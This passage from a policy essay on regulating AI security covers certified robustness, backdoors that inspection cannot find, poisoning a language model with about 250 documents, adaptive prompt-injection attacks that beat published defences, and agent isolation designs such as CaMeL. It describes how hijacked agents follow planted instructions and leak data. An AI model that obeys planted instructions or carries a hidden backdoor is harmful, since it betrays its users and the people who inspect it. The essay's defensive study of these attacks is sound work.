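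An agency that can update its documents may fail to do so. NIST can revise its guidance without asking Congress, but its security overlays for AI are still unfinished. Manufacturers may also lobby against new tests, and they have more time and money to respond to a consultation than the people who own their products.

A deadline would help with both problems. The law could give the agency 60 days after a serious new attack to decide whether to change the tests, and require it to publish its reasons. Changes to the annex would still come too late to protect the first victims, so the annex works best alongside a general duty.

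### Licensed private regulators

Clark and Hadfield, who both had positions at OpenAI when they wrote, propose leaving the detailed work of regulation to a market. A government sets the outcome it wants and licenses private regulators, which can be companies or non-profit organisations. Every company in the industry must buy regulatory services from one of them. These regulators compete for customers under the supervision of the government, which can act against those that fail. Clark and Hadfield distinguish this from self-regulation because the government chooses the outcome.

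Their example is adversarial attacks on the AI models in commercial drones. A government might allow no more than one crash caused by such an attack per million flights. One private regulator could require manufacturers to test their drones against altered landing markers. Another might let them skip some of those tests if the drone also carried a radar. When a new attack appeared, either regulator could change its requirements the same week. Each would also have a commercial reason to find a cheap defence, which it could offer to its customers.

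Manufacturers may choose the most lenient regulator, a danger Clark and Hadfield take seriously. Their examples of private oversight going wrong include the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis and the arrangements behind the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. They find more hope in the private certification of medical devices, but that record is also mixed. A German certifier approved the quality system of the French company PIP, which was filling breast implants with industrial silicone.

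Rare attacks make lenient regulators hard to identify. Suppose one regulator's customers make 500,000 flights a year and suffer crashes at twice the permitted rate. We would expect one crash a year, and the chance of seeing none is

*e*^−1 ≈ 0.37.

This regulator would appear to have a perfect record in more than a third of years. A good record is also weak evidence about the future if attackers haven't taken an interest in drones yet. The government would have to inspect the regulators' methods as well as their results, which requires much of the expertise it hoped to get from the market.

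### Liability

Under liability rules, manufacturers choose their own precautions and pay if those precautions fail. The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, and it counts software, including AI systems, as a product. Victims must prove harm, a defect and a causal link between them, but not negligence. Courts may presume some of this when the technology makes proof excessively difficult. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that the public is entitled to expect, and courts must take relevant cybersecurity requirements into account.

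Under Article 13 of the directive, a manufacturer owes the victim full compensation even if a third party contributed to the harm caused by a defect. The recitals give the example of somebody who exploits a cybersecurity vulnerability. If an attacker used a defective assistant to turn on a family's oven and the kitchen burned down, the family could claim the whole loss from the assistant's manufacturer. The manufacturer could try to recover the money from the attacker, if the attacker is found. A court may award less if the family was also at fault, for instance by failing to install a security update.

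The attack would not by itself prove that the assistant was defective, because the public cannot expect a product to resist every attack. The manufacturer can also defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states may exclude this defence in some cases.

The relevant knowledge includes anything that becomes available while the product is still under the manufacturer's control, and a manufacturer that can send updates generally keeps that control. The defence therefore becomes much weaker once researchers publish the oven attack. The manufacturer can also be liable for failing to supply an update that the product needs to stay safe. Its duty therefore grows with public knowledge of attacks, without any official having to revise a document.

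But the directive covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that people do not use exclusively for work, and the destruction or corruption of private data. Customers have no claim under it if an agent forwards their emails to an attacker, because the agent copies the data without destroying or corrupting it. An applicant who misses out on a job because somebody manipulated the ranking has no claim either.

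Liability also comes late, since a victim has to suffer harm and then win a case. A start-up with €50,000 in the bank has much less to fear from a €5 million claim than a large manufacturer does. Compulsory insurance would reduce this problem, because an insurer would want to see some precautions before covering the start-up.

### Testing or approval before release

Under the last design, the government or an approved tester examines a model before the public can use it. Three bills before the US Congress in December 2026 would introduce some version of this for the most advanced models, but none of them is law.

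*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act goes furthest on approval, which developers would need before releasing a model. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, is the only one with sponsors from both parties. It would set binding standards and place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before release or internal use.

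The MONITOR and FRONTIER bills rely on independent verification organisations to do the testing. In the July version of FRONTIER, a federal official would license and oversee these organisations, an arrangement that resembles Clark and Hadfield's proposal. If developers can choose their own verifier, the problem of lenient regulators returns. The White House has already told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December.

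A tester can try every known attack on a model and refuse approval if too many succeed. Attacks that appear after release are harder to deal with, because the approval covers only what the tester saw. Testing a language model also reveals little about a home assistant that another company later builds on it and connects to an oven. The regulator would need the power to reopen an approval, and preferably to restrict one use without stopping the others. The SAFE draft would let the Commerce Secretary order an emergency halt almost immediately. That might help in a disaster, but a Secretary would probably hesitate to shut down a model used by millions over some kitchen fires caused by one home assistant.

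SAFE would also hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. It should specify whether this includes actions by hijacked models. The developer did not intend the harm, but NIST, the NSA and CISA treat a hijacked agent as acting on instructions.

Most of SAFE's measures would take effect only after 18 months, longer than the EU's 16-month postponement. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay SAFE's biggest problem, but part of it may be unavoidable. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a US think tank, criticised an earlier proposal for a federal framework because it depended on evaluation methods and certified assessors that did not exist yet and would take years to develop. It warned that if Congress overrode state laws first, there could be a period with neither state rules nor working federal ones. The Senate draft from September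 would have overridden state laws, but the three December bills leave stronger state laws in place.

Starting approvals before the tests are ready also carries a risk. Customers would reasonably assume that an approved model was secure, and might then give it access they would otherwise have withheld.

### Certainty or a current rule

Companies can be certain that they comply with a rule only if it stays the same long enough for them to design, test and sell a product. A rule that keeps up with attackers may have to change several times in that period. The EU's presumption of conformity favours certainty, because a provider can keep relying on a cited standard after researchers publish an attack that the standard's tests miss, unless an authority proves that the product falls short. General duties and liability favour keeping up with new attacks, but a company may learn only in court that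 its precautions were inadequate.

Legislators can reduce this conflict by setting in advance the parts of a response that do not depend on the attack. For example, a law could give manufacturers 24 hours after a credible report to disconnect hijacked assistants from ovens, and 30 days to retest them. Companies could plan for those deadlines today, and the deadlines would also apply to attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

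The presumption could also expire. A provider that passed this year's tests might keep it for twelve months and then have to take the new ones. Annual testing would be expensive for small companies, so it makes more sense for products that can injure people than for software that suggests recipes.

A numerical pass mark would not remove the conflict either, because a product that stops 99.5 per cent of this year's prompt injections might stop only half of next year's.

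## What theory can prove about attacks, and what a rule can therefore demand

A mathematical proof covers every attack of the kind it describes, including those nobody has tried. As long as its assumptions hold, it stays valid when attackers learn something new, whereas a test result can go out of date. Researchers have proved that some defences work and that some kinds of inspection must fail. Legislators need to know about both so that they don't require something companies can't do, or require too little and leave people needlessly exposed.

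### Robustness as a worst case

The usual formal definition of robustness comes from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). The developer looks for the weights that solve this problem:

min over *θ* of E [ max over *δ* in *S* of *L*(*θ*, *x* + *δ*, *y*) ]

*θ* stands for the model's weights, *x* for an input such as a photograph, and *y* for its correct label. The attacker's change to the input is *δ*, and *S* is the set of changes the threat model allows. The loss, *L*, measures how wrong the model's answer is, and E means the average over the inputs the model might meet. For each input, the attacker picks the allowed change that makes the loss largest. The developer picks the weights that minimize the average of these worst-case losses.

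Suppose *L* is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The part in brackets is then 1 whenever at least one allowed change produces a wrong answer, so an average of 0.2 means an attacker could cause a mistake on a fifth of all inputs.

Adversarial training is an attempt to solve this problem. Finding the worst change exactly is usually too hard for a large network, so developers train against the worst change they can find. Testers have the same difficulty. A tester who fools a model on 20 per cent of the inputs tested has shown that the model can be fooled on at least 20 per cent of them, but only a proof can show that the share is no higher.

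The definition also shows that a duty to withstand attacks has no precise content until somebody specifies *S*. Article 15(5) of the EU's AI Act doesn't specify it, and probably shouldn't, because outsiders can do different things to a road-sign reader than to an email agent. But a rule can require each provider to write down its own *S* and defend it. This takes little work, and an inspector can compare the answer with what outsiders can do to the system.

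No rule can sensibly demand robustness to every change. If *S* had no limits, an attacker could replace a photograph of a stop sign with one of a speed limit sign, and the model would be right to change its answer.

### A guarantee for every small change

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved a robustness guarantee that works for any classifier, however large. Others had already proposed randomized smoothing but had proved weaker guarantees for it.

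The method starts with an ordinary classifier, *f*. The developer makes many copies of the input, adds noise to each, runs *f* on all of them, and returns the most common answer. The noise is Gaussian, meaning each pixel's value changes by a random amount drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation *σ*. This procedure is a new, "smoothed" classifier, *g*.

Let *p*A be the probability that *f* gives the most common answer on a noisy copy, and *p*B the probability that it gives the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that *g* gives the same answer for every altered input closer to the original than

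*R* = (*σ*/2)(Φ⁻¹(*p*A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*B)).

Φ(*z*) is the probability that a random number from the standard bell curve falls below *z*, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability back to the matching *z*. For example, about 90 per cent of such numbers fall below 1.28, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28.

Take *σ* = 0.5, *p*A = 0.9 and *p*B = 0.1. Then

*R* = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) ≈ 0.64.

The proof relies on the noise being much larger than the attacker's change. The noisy copies of the original photograph form a cloud, and a small change to the photograph moves the cloud only slightly. Most of the new cloud overlaps the old one, so the vote can change only by a limited amount. Cohen and colleagues worked out the worst classifier consistent with *p*A. In the example, if the attacker moves the photograph a distance of 0.3, even that classifier gives the original answer on about 75 per cent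 of the noisy copies. At a distance of 0.64 that share falls to 50 per cent, and the guarantee ends. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from these two probabilities alone.

Nobody can calculate *p*A exactly for a neural network, so the developer estimates it from a sample of noisy copies, and the guarantee holds only with high probability. The sample has to be large. If 100 copies all get the same answer, we can be 99.9 per cent confident that *p*A is at least 0.933, which gives a radius of about 0.75 when *σ* is 0.5. If 100,000 copies all agree, the radius is about 1.9. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) puts the usual number of samples in the tens or hundreds of thousands per input.

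The noise also makes the classifier less accurate. Cohen and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, with these results:

| Radius | Right answer with no attack | Right answer, and certified at this radius | Noise level *σ* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% | 1.00 |

*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) improves on this by using a second model to set the noise level for each input. On ImageNet it reports a relative gain of 17.1 per cent over earlier methods at a radius of 1.0, which would raise a certified accuracy of 40 per cent to about 47. The method needs roughly 60 per cent more computation. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) describes a way to certify inputs almost ten times faster.

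Another approach needs no sampling. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) build networks whose output can never change faster than the input. If such a network prefers one answer by a wide enough margin, no small change to the input can overturn it, and this guarantee is certain rather than probable. Most earlier networks of this type had at most 32 million weights, while LipNeXt has one to two billion. Model size is therefore becoming a weaker excuse for lacking a certificate, at least for image classifiers.

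### What the radius covers

The distance in these guarantees is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixels, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. A radius of 0.64 would cover an attack that changes one pixel by 163 of the 255 steps between black and white, or 100 pixels by 16 steps each. A sticker that changes 400 pixels by half their range is at a distance of 10, more than fifteen times that radius, so the guarantee would not cover it.

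Hidden text in a document has no comparable measure of distance. The proof relies on small changes, such as a slightly brighter pixel, and no word is slightly different from "reject" in that sense. Researchers can count changed words instead. *SMSR* (2026) describes certificates for text that limit the share of words an attacker controls, and adapts the idea to an agent's stored memories. This could help an assistant that draws on twenty stored notes if an attacker has planted only one or two of them. It can't help software that reads a CV, because the applicant wrote every word. Smoothing is also still little used for text and takes a lot of computation, according to *CluCERT* (2025).

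A regulator could therefore require a certificate for some systems. The FDA could require the maker of a device that looks for tumours in scans to report its certified accuracy at a stated radius, and could check the calculation. The certificate would stay valid even if someone found a better way to choose pixel changes within that radius. Requiring a similar certificate for a chatbot that reads emails from strangers would be pointless, because nobody knows how to produce one.

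It is less clear whether regulators should want certificates for small changes. *Putting Adversarial Machine Learning to the Test* (Hamon and Junklewitz, 2022), from the European Commission's own research centre, argues that threat models based on the size of such changes are of limited use for real-world problems. Attackers try to keep their costs down, so a sophisticated attack matters only if nothing simpler works. The people who held up masks to fool ID.me's face verification did not need to calculate anything. Certificates probably belong in the rules where an attacker can alter a digital image directly and a person might check the image, but a general duty to obtain them would mostly make products less accurate.

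### Backdoors that inspection cannot find

Certificates describe how a model responds to changed inputs. A buyer may also want to know whether the supplier has planted a backdoor, but *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that in some cases no practical inspection can detect one.

In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves or refuses loans. The company secretly keeps a key that lets it change a few insignificant digits in any application and get whatever decision it wants. It could sell this service to applicants. The bank tests the model on past applications and finds it accurate, because the model behaves normally without the key.

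Goldwasser and colleagues proved two results. One applies to any classifier that an inspector can query but can't look inside. The inspector will not find even one input on which the backdoored model differs from a version without the backdoor. Seeing some altered inputs that trigger the backdoor also does not help anyone produce new ones.

The other result is stronger but covers fewer models. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that even an inspector with all the weights and the training data can't do meaningfully better than guess whether there is a backdoor. Their proof covers two simple kinds of model, one of them a neural network with a single hidden layer, but nothing like a modern language model.

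Both results rest on unproven assumptions from cryptography. The first assumes that secure digital signatures exist, and the second assumes that certain mathematical problems are hard for every efficient algorithm. Most cryptographers believe these assumptions, and much of internet security relies on similar ones. "Efficient" means that the inspector's computing time grows at a manageable rate as the model gets larger. An inspector with unlimited time could find the backdoor.

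The theorem is a problem for certificates of robustness, because a dishonest supplier could deliver a model that no efficient inspector can distinguish from a perfectly robust one, although every input to it has an adversarial example. A buyer should therefore not rely on the supplier's claim to have used a robust training method. Randomised smoothing still works if the buyer applies it, since its proof assumes nothing about the underlying classifier. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest this remedy but warn that the buyer must know how large the supplier's secret changes to an input can be. A supplier who knows how much noise the buyer will add can plan for larger changes.

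They also considered having the supplier prove that it ran the agreed training program correctly, using random numbers that it could not manipulate. This takes considerably more computation than ordinary training, and it works only when the supplier provides nothing but computing power. If the buyer also relies on the supplier to design the training, there is no agreed program to check. Brief further training by the buyer may not remove a backdoor, because at least some of these backdoors survive it.

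A law should therefore not make a buyer certify, from inspection alone, that a purchased model contains no backdoor, because an honest buyer could not know this and a careless one could sign anyway. This also limits what the AI Act's duty to "detect" model poisoning can require of providers. A duty to look for known kinds of backdoor is still reasonable, because many attackers will use crude methods.

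The theorem strengthens the case for rules about how a model was made. A regulator can require suppliers to record who trained the model, on what data and with what code, and can make them liable for any backdoors they planted. The AI Act's requirement for written agreements with suppliers helps if buyers use it to get training records as well as the finished model. Nobody yet knows whether someone with access to all of a large language model's weights could always find a backdoor, so legislators should not assume that they could.

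### When a poisoned model gives its trigger away

The attacker Goldwasser and colleagues describe controls the training itself. According to *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026), an outsider who can only slip bad examples into the training data has less power.

Kaneko considers backdoors that an attacker installs only through the labels of poisoned examples, and proves that a defender with enough similar examples can learn the rule that decides which inputs trigger the bad behaviour. If training on 500 labelled examples teaches the model this rule, a defender with 500 similar examples can run the same training and get a model that recognises the triggers. A rule too hard for the defender to learn would also have been too hard for the poisoned model to learn, and the attack would have failed. In experiments on four language models with seven to nine billion weights,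 no backdoor was both effective and impossible to reconstruct, which is consistent with the proof.

However, the defender needs those examples, including inputs that trigger the backdoor, and a company that has just downloaded a model has none. Kaneko also distinguishes reconstructing a known backdoor from discovering that one exists. The result is therefore most useful after an attack, when the victims' logs may contain the triggering inputs.

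This is a good argument for keeping and sharing logs. The AI Act's six-month minimum could be too short for a backdoor that an attacker rarely uses, and one hospital or bank may never collect enough examples by itself. An authority that gathered incident reports from all of a model's users might collect enough. However, the proof does not support any duty to find a backdoor before the first incident.

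### How many poisoned documents an attacker needs

Developers of large models once argued that poisoning training data would get harder as datasets grew, because an attacker would have to control a fixed percentage of the text.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this in what were then the largest experiments of their kind. The team, which included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic, trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. The larger models were trained on far more text. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, and they trained every combination three times. They counted an attack as successful if the model produced gibberish when a trigger phrase appeared and wrote normally otherwise.

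The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. For the largest model, which was trained on 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words), the 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the text. In smaller fine-tuning experiments, including some on Llama 3.1 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, success also depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data.

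The researchers chose gibberish, a fairly harmless result, because they could measure it during training. An attack might need more documents to produce more dangerous behaviour or to work on today's largest models. In one of the experiments, further training on clean text also weakened a different backdoor, though only slowly. These are good reasons not to treat 250 documents as a fixed threshold, but the argument from percentages still fails.

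A rule that limited poisoned data to a percentage would therefore give little protection. For the largest model in the experiments, a limit of 0.1 per cent would allow about 155,000 poisoned documents of the size the researchers used, more than 600 times the 250 they needed. Reading a sample of 4,000 items, as China's standard requires, would almost certainly miss all 250 in a dataset of that size.

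Controls on where data comes from make more sense. Besides keeping the source records recommended in the UK's voluntary code, a developer can limit how much it takes from any one source and give less trust to sites that changed hands recently. An attacker who needs only 250 documents could still spread them over 250 websites, so regulators can demand such controls as a reasonable precaution but not as a guarantee. Nobody has yet shown how much harder these controls would make an attack, and a regulator that wants to set a minimum standard would need to fund that research.

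### Attackers who know the defence

No certificate comparable to the one from randomised smoothing exists for prompt injection and jailbreaks, so developers rely mostly on tests. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) is the clearest warning against trusting those tests too much. It examined 12 published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. The defences included special instructions to the model, extra training, filters, and checks that depend on a secret.

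The researchers, several of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked each defence with methods adapted to it. They used automated attacks and ran a competition with more than 500 human participants. The attackers succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences, and 71 per cent of the time against one filter. People were the strongest attackers. On a selected group of tasks, an automated search succeeded in 69 per cent of cases, while the participants together succeeded in all of them.

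Nasr and colleagues conclude that a test can never prove a defence robust, only that a serious attempt failed to break it. They add that defences with near-perfect scores on public tests are often among the easiest to break with a new attack.

An attack's success rate also depends on the number of attempts, so a company could truthfully advertise very different figures for the same model. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.5, a 2025 model, in coding tasks. An adaptive attacker succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 per cent with ten and 63.0 per cent with a hundred.

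Newer models resist familiar attacks much better than older ones. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) ran 949 standard injection tests on each of five models with no added defence. The attacks succeeded in 36.1 per cent of tests on GPT-4.1, 1.5 per cent on Claude Fable 5 and none on GPT-5.5. The researchers warn against reading this as immunity, because large adaptive tests have broken every leading model examined so far. But a buyer can no longer learn much about the best models from a fixed set of attacks, since nearly all of those models pass.

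A rule that accepts a pass on a published list of attacks as proof of security is therefore unsound, and it becomes less reliable over time. Regulators can instead require that people who know how the system's defences work make a serious attempt to break it. The survey by Jiang and colleagues recommends this for high-risk systems before release, with some testers who can see inside the model and others who cannot, and suggests that the results could support procurement and certification. For the draft European standard, the important details would be how many attempts the testers made, how long they had and what they knew, because a failure rate is almost meaningless without them.

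The research does not establish how much testing effort is enough, but regulators could base the requirement on what a real attacker could gain. Testers might spend a few days on an assistant that books meeting rooms and several months on an agent that can move a company's money. This would be a rough measure, but it is better than giving both the same hundred questions.

### Limiting what a hijacked agent can do

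Programmers stopped SQL injection by changing how programs were designed, rather than by recognising malicious text. Narisetty and colleagues argue that security for agents likewise has to come from outside the model. If a model may obey a planted instruction, the program around it should ensure that obeying does little harm.

The best-known design of this kind is CaMeL, which Google DeepMind researchers presented in 2025. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that CaMeL uses two language models, an idea that Willison proposed in 2023. One, the privileged model, sees the user's request but never the contents of emails, web pages or other untrusted material. It writes a short program that lists the steps of the task. The other, the quarantined model, reads the untrusted material and extracts what the program needs, but it has no tools. Ordinary software then runs the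 program.

Suppose a user asks an agent to find the notes from a meeting and send a summary to a colleague, Ana. The privileged model writes a program that fetches the notes, has the quarantined model summarise them, and emails the summary to Ana. If the notes contain a hidden instruction to email the company's accounts to a stranger, the quarantined model may well try to follow it, but it can't send anything, and the program has no step that emails a stranger.

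Sometimes the program needs an untrusted value, such as an email address that the quarantined model finds in a message. An attacker could plant a false address there. CaMeL therefore labels each value with its source and the people allowed to read it. Before the agent uses a tool, a policy checks those labels and can block the call.

This protection makes agents somewhat less useful. Narisetty and colleagues report that agents completed 77 per cent of the tasks in a common test with CaMeL, against 84 per cent without it, and that no attack within its threat model succeeded. CaMeL also used almost three times as many tokens, which makes it slower and more expensive. Peters-Gill and colleagues, who include one of CaMeL's designers, found a larger drop in a test where several agents share professional tasks. CaMeL reduced the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models,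 and by 13.4 points for the two strongest. The loss will probably keep shrinking as models get better at planning a task before they have seen the material.

Peters-Gill and colleagues also found that the guarantee does not carry over to groups of agents. Each agent in their experiment used CaMeL correctly, but one put text from a database into its request to another, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. The second agent therefore followed an instruction planted in that text and sent job applicants' details to an outsider. The researchers proved that, under mild assumptions, this weakness exists in any such group that handles untrusted data.

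Their solution, multi-CaMeL, makes agents pass instructions and data to each other separately. In their tests, attacks succeeded 12.9 per cent of the time with no protection, 0.2 per cent with CaMeL on each agent and never with multi-CaMeL. In the test of professional tasks, scores fell by a further 3.2 points on average with multi-CaMeL, and by less than one point for the two strongest models.

Another successor, CaMeLoT, checks the whole program before the agent takes its first step. If a company requires approval before anyone disconnects a computer from its network, CaMeLoT can reject a plan that lacks the approval and show the model where the plan went wrong. It sometimes rejects safe plans too. *SPA* (2026), also a successor, deals with agents that remember things between requests, where an attacker could plant something today that takes effect next week.

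All these figures warrant caution because, as Narisetty and colleagues point out, researchers have tested such designs mostly against fixed sets of attacks. The 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had also done well in such tests. Narisetty and colleagues ran a small adaptive test on Progent, which checks each use of a tool against a set of rules. Progent cut the success rate of ordinary attacks from 25.8 to 4.2 per cent, and an attack adapted to it did no better, at 2.6 per cent. They used only one small model and one type of attack, so the result is encouraging but far from conclusive.

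### What a proof about agents covers

Some designs now have a proof as well as a test. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) considers an agent that fixes its plan before it reads anything untrusted. When the agent first reads untrusted text, a monitor outside the model permanently removes every tool that a planted instruction could use.

Dongol compares this agent with an imaginary one that has the same plan and monitor but never obeys planted instructions. The real agent counts as secure if it leaks only what the imaginary one would also leak. This test is sensible because some disclosure is intended. An assistant that sends its user's free dates to anyone who asks for a meeting will also send them to an attacker who asks for one, without any injection.

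Dongol proved that the agent is secure in this sense whatever the attacker writes, and used software to check every step of the proof. The proof assumes that each planted instruction causes at most one use of a tool, that the model does not use secrets to decide when to obey, and that the attacker sees the agent's messages but not their exact timing. It covers only leaks, so it does not rule out an agent deleting files without revealing anything. It also does not cover groups of agents, or agents that choose each step as they go, as many popular ones do.

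If the monitor removes the email tool even a moment after the agent reads a stranger's message, an attacker can use the gap. But without the tool, the agent can't answer the message. As Dongol notes, a monitor that refused everything would be perfectly secure and useless, so somebody has to check separately that the agent still does its job.

These results weaken the argument that regulators can ask little of language models because nobody can stop every prompt injection. A rule can require that an agent lose unrestricted power to send data or spend money once it has read strangers' text. An inspector can check this from the agent's design, without predicting future attacks. This fits the AI Act's requirement to "control" attacks and the advice from six security agencies to limit agents' access. But an authority that approves each agent separately can't assume that they are safe as a group.

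These designs protect actions much better than they protect judgements. In software that ranks CVs, the quarantined model would still read the hidden line, which could change the score as the applicant intended. Hidden text can also make a summary false. For such systems, the law still has to rely on adaptive testing and human review of the results. Legislators must also decide how much loss of usefulness they can impose. A loss of thirteen points may be acceptable for an agent with access to medical records but too much for one that plans holidays.

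Human approval can restore some of the lost usefulness, but its protection depends on what the approval covers. Dongol examined an agent whose user approves each reply before it goes out. If the approval allows whatever message comes next, a planted instruction can make the agent send private data first, and the monitor then blocks the real reply. If the approval covers only the exact message the user saw, the attacker can't get any other message out, but an attacker who can time the replies may still learn whether a secret matches the approved text. A law that requires "human approval" for an agent's actions should therefore require approval of the exact message or payment, including the recipient.

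## Should understanding come before rules?

Developers can certify an image classifier against small changes to an image and limit what a hijacked agent can do, but nobody has a comparable way to measure how well a language model resists planted instructions. Some people think governments should learn more about attacks before they regulate, while others think waiting to regulate is part of the reason we know so little.

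### The argument for waiting

The argument starts from three things that a workable security rule needs. Its drafters have to define the threat, or companies cannot know what their products must resist. Inspectors need something they can measure, or they cannot tell a secure product from an insecure one. Companies need a remedy that works. A rule that lacks any of these, the argument goes, will produce paperwork or, worse, false assurance.

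Rules on car brakes meet all three conditions. A regulator can set a speed and a stopping distance, an inspector can drive the car and measure, and a manufacturer whose car fails can fit better brakes. A rule that an AI assistant must withstand prompt injection meets none of them well. An attacker can word the malicious instruction in any way, the failure rate depends on how often the attacker tries, and known defences are only partial. A hospital that trusted an assistant certified under such a rule could end up less secure than it would have been without the rule.

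This is a good argument against requiring a result that nobody can measure, but a much weaker one against requiring particular conduct. For example, a rule that bars AI agents from making unapproved payments after reading emails from strangers meets all three conditions, because its drafters need only a rough idea of the threat. The argument therefore rules out less regulation than people who use it tend to assume.

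### What lawyers asked researchers for

In *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning*, Siva Kumar, Albert and colleagues (2018) asked machine-learning researchers to supply some of the missing understanding. In one of their examples, a consumer drone crashes because adversarial examples fool its image recognition. If a victim had sued the manufacturer for negligence in 2018, the court would have had no industry standard by which to judge the manufacturer's precautions against adversarial examples.

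Siva Kumar and colleagues wanted researchers to test attacks and defences on public benchmarks and to report the shortcomings of new defences. Researchers have since built many benchmarks, but adaptive attackers have beaten defences that had nearly perfect scores. A good score is therefore weak evidence that a manufacturer took enough care.

The paper also asked researchers to rank threats by how much they matter in practice. It suggested DREAD, a method from software security that rates an attack by the damage it could do, how reliably it works, how easy it is to carry out, how many people it affects and how easily an attacker could discover it. An instruction hidden in an email to an agent would rate highly on most of these, while an attack that requires changing individual pixels inside a car's camera system would not. Such a ranking could keep regulators from concentrating on the attacks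 that academics find most interesting. The ratings still depend on judgement, and experts can disagree. Microsoft and the US vulnerability database, for example, rated EchoLeak differently.

Another request was to build systems with logs and alerts that let investigators reconstruct an attack. This has proved the easiest request to turn into law, because legislators can require logs without a theory of how attacks work. Siva Kumar and colleagues also warned researchers to consider civil liberties. A dissident might wear specially printed glasses to evade a government's face recognition, and a broad ban on fooling AI systems would make that a crime.

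The paper could not say who would be liable for the crash if the drone's manufacturer had taken its model from a public collection, converted it to run on different software and rented a cloud service to run it. Legislators could settle this without research because they only had to decide who should bear the loss. The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes the manufacturer liable for defective products. But a court must still decide whether the drone was defective, and a standard would make that easier.

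### Evidence-based AI policy

The argument for waiting is now usually called "evidence-based AI policy". *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collects examples of the argument before criticising them. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, called for an approach based on empirical evidence when he vetoed SB 1047, a 2024 bill on catastrophic risks from AI. In the same year, seventeen researchers argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policies.

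Several supporters want policy to focus on marginal risk, the risk that AI adds to that of existing technology. An email agent, for example, could be compared with an employee, who can also fall for a fraudulent email. If attackers fool agents less often than they fool people, a strict rule on agents might push companies back to having employees do the work, which would be less secure. To find out, regulators would need counts of both kinds of fraud, and companies hold most of the data.

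Supporters have increasingly asked governments to help produce evidence as well as consult it, for instance by requiring large developers to disclose more and by protecting outside researchers. That brings them close to their critics, but the two sides still disagree, mainly about what governments should do before the evidence arrives. The history of two older technologies offers some guidance.

### HAWK, a signature scheme that failed in time

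Cryptographers come closer than most engineers to putting understanding before rules. A digital signature scheme lets a computer check who sent a file and whether anyone has altered it. Quantum computers could eventually break most of the schemes in use, so in 2022 NIST asked for additional schemes that would resist them. NIST publishes the candidates and invites people to break them. Liu (2025) repeated the invitation on NIST's behalf in *reminder about "Additional Digital Signatures for Post-Quantum Cryptography," round 2*.

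NIST advanced HAWK and eight other candidates to the third round on 14 May 2026, after 18 months of evaluation, according to its *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (2026). But a participant in the mailing-list discussion *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates* (2026) quoted NIST's statement that HAWK needed "a more complete understanding" of its relatively novel security assumptions.

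HAWK's designers started with a lattice, a regular grid of points in a space of many dimensions, and disguised it with a mathematical transformation. An attacker would have to recognise that the disguised grid and the original had the same shape. Earlier researchers had proved that finding a certain hidden symmetry in the lattice would make an attack possible, but they had not shown whether anyone could find one. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how its model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found such a symmetry in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000. For HAWK's smallest key size, this reduced the work of recovering a secret key from about 2^64 operations to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger keys remained impractical to attack.

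Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and published it on 28 July. The designers withdrew the scheme about 17 hours later, according to Qtonic Quantum (2026), a company newsletter, and NIST's *Round 3 Additional Signatures* records the withdrawal. They could have restored the security by doubling the key size, but the cryptography blog post *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that HAWK's whole attraction was its efficiency, which larger keys would have removed. Nobody had deployed HAWK, so no customer had to replace anything.

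NIST could run this process because it had everything the argument for waiting requires. The threat was an attacker who recovers the secret key or forges a signature. Reviewers could express HAWK's security as the number of operations needed to break it. The remedy was a larger key or one of the other eight candidates.

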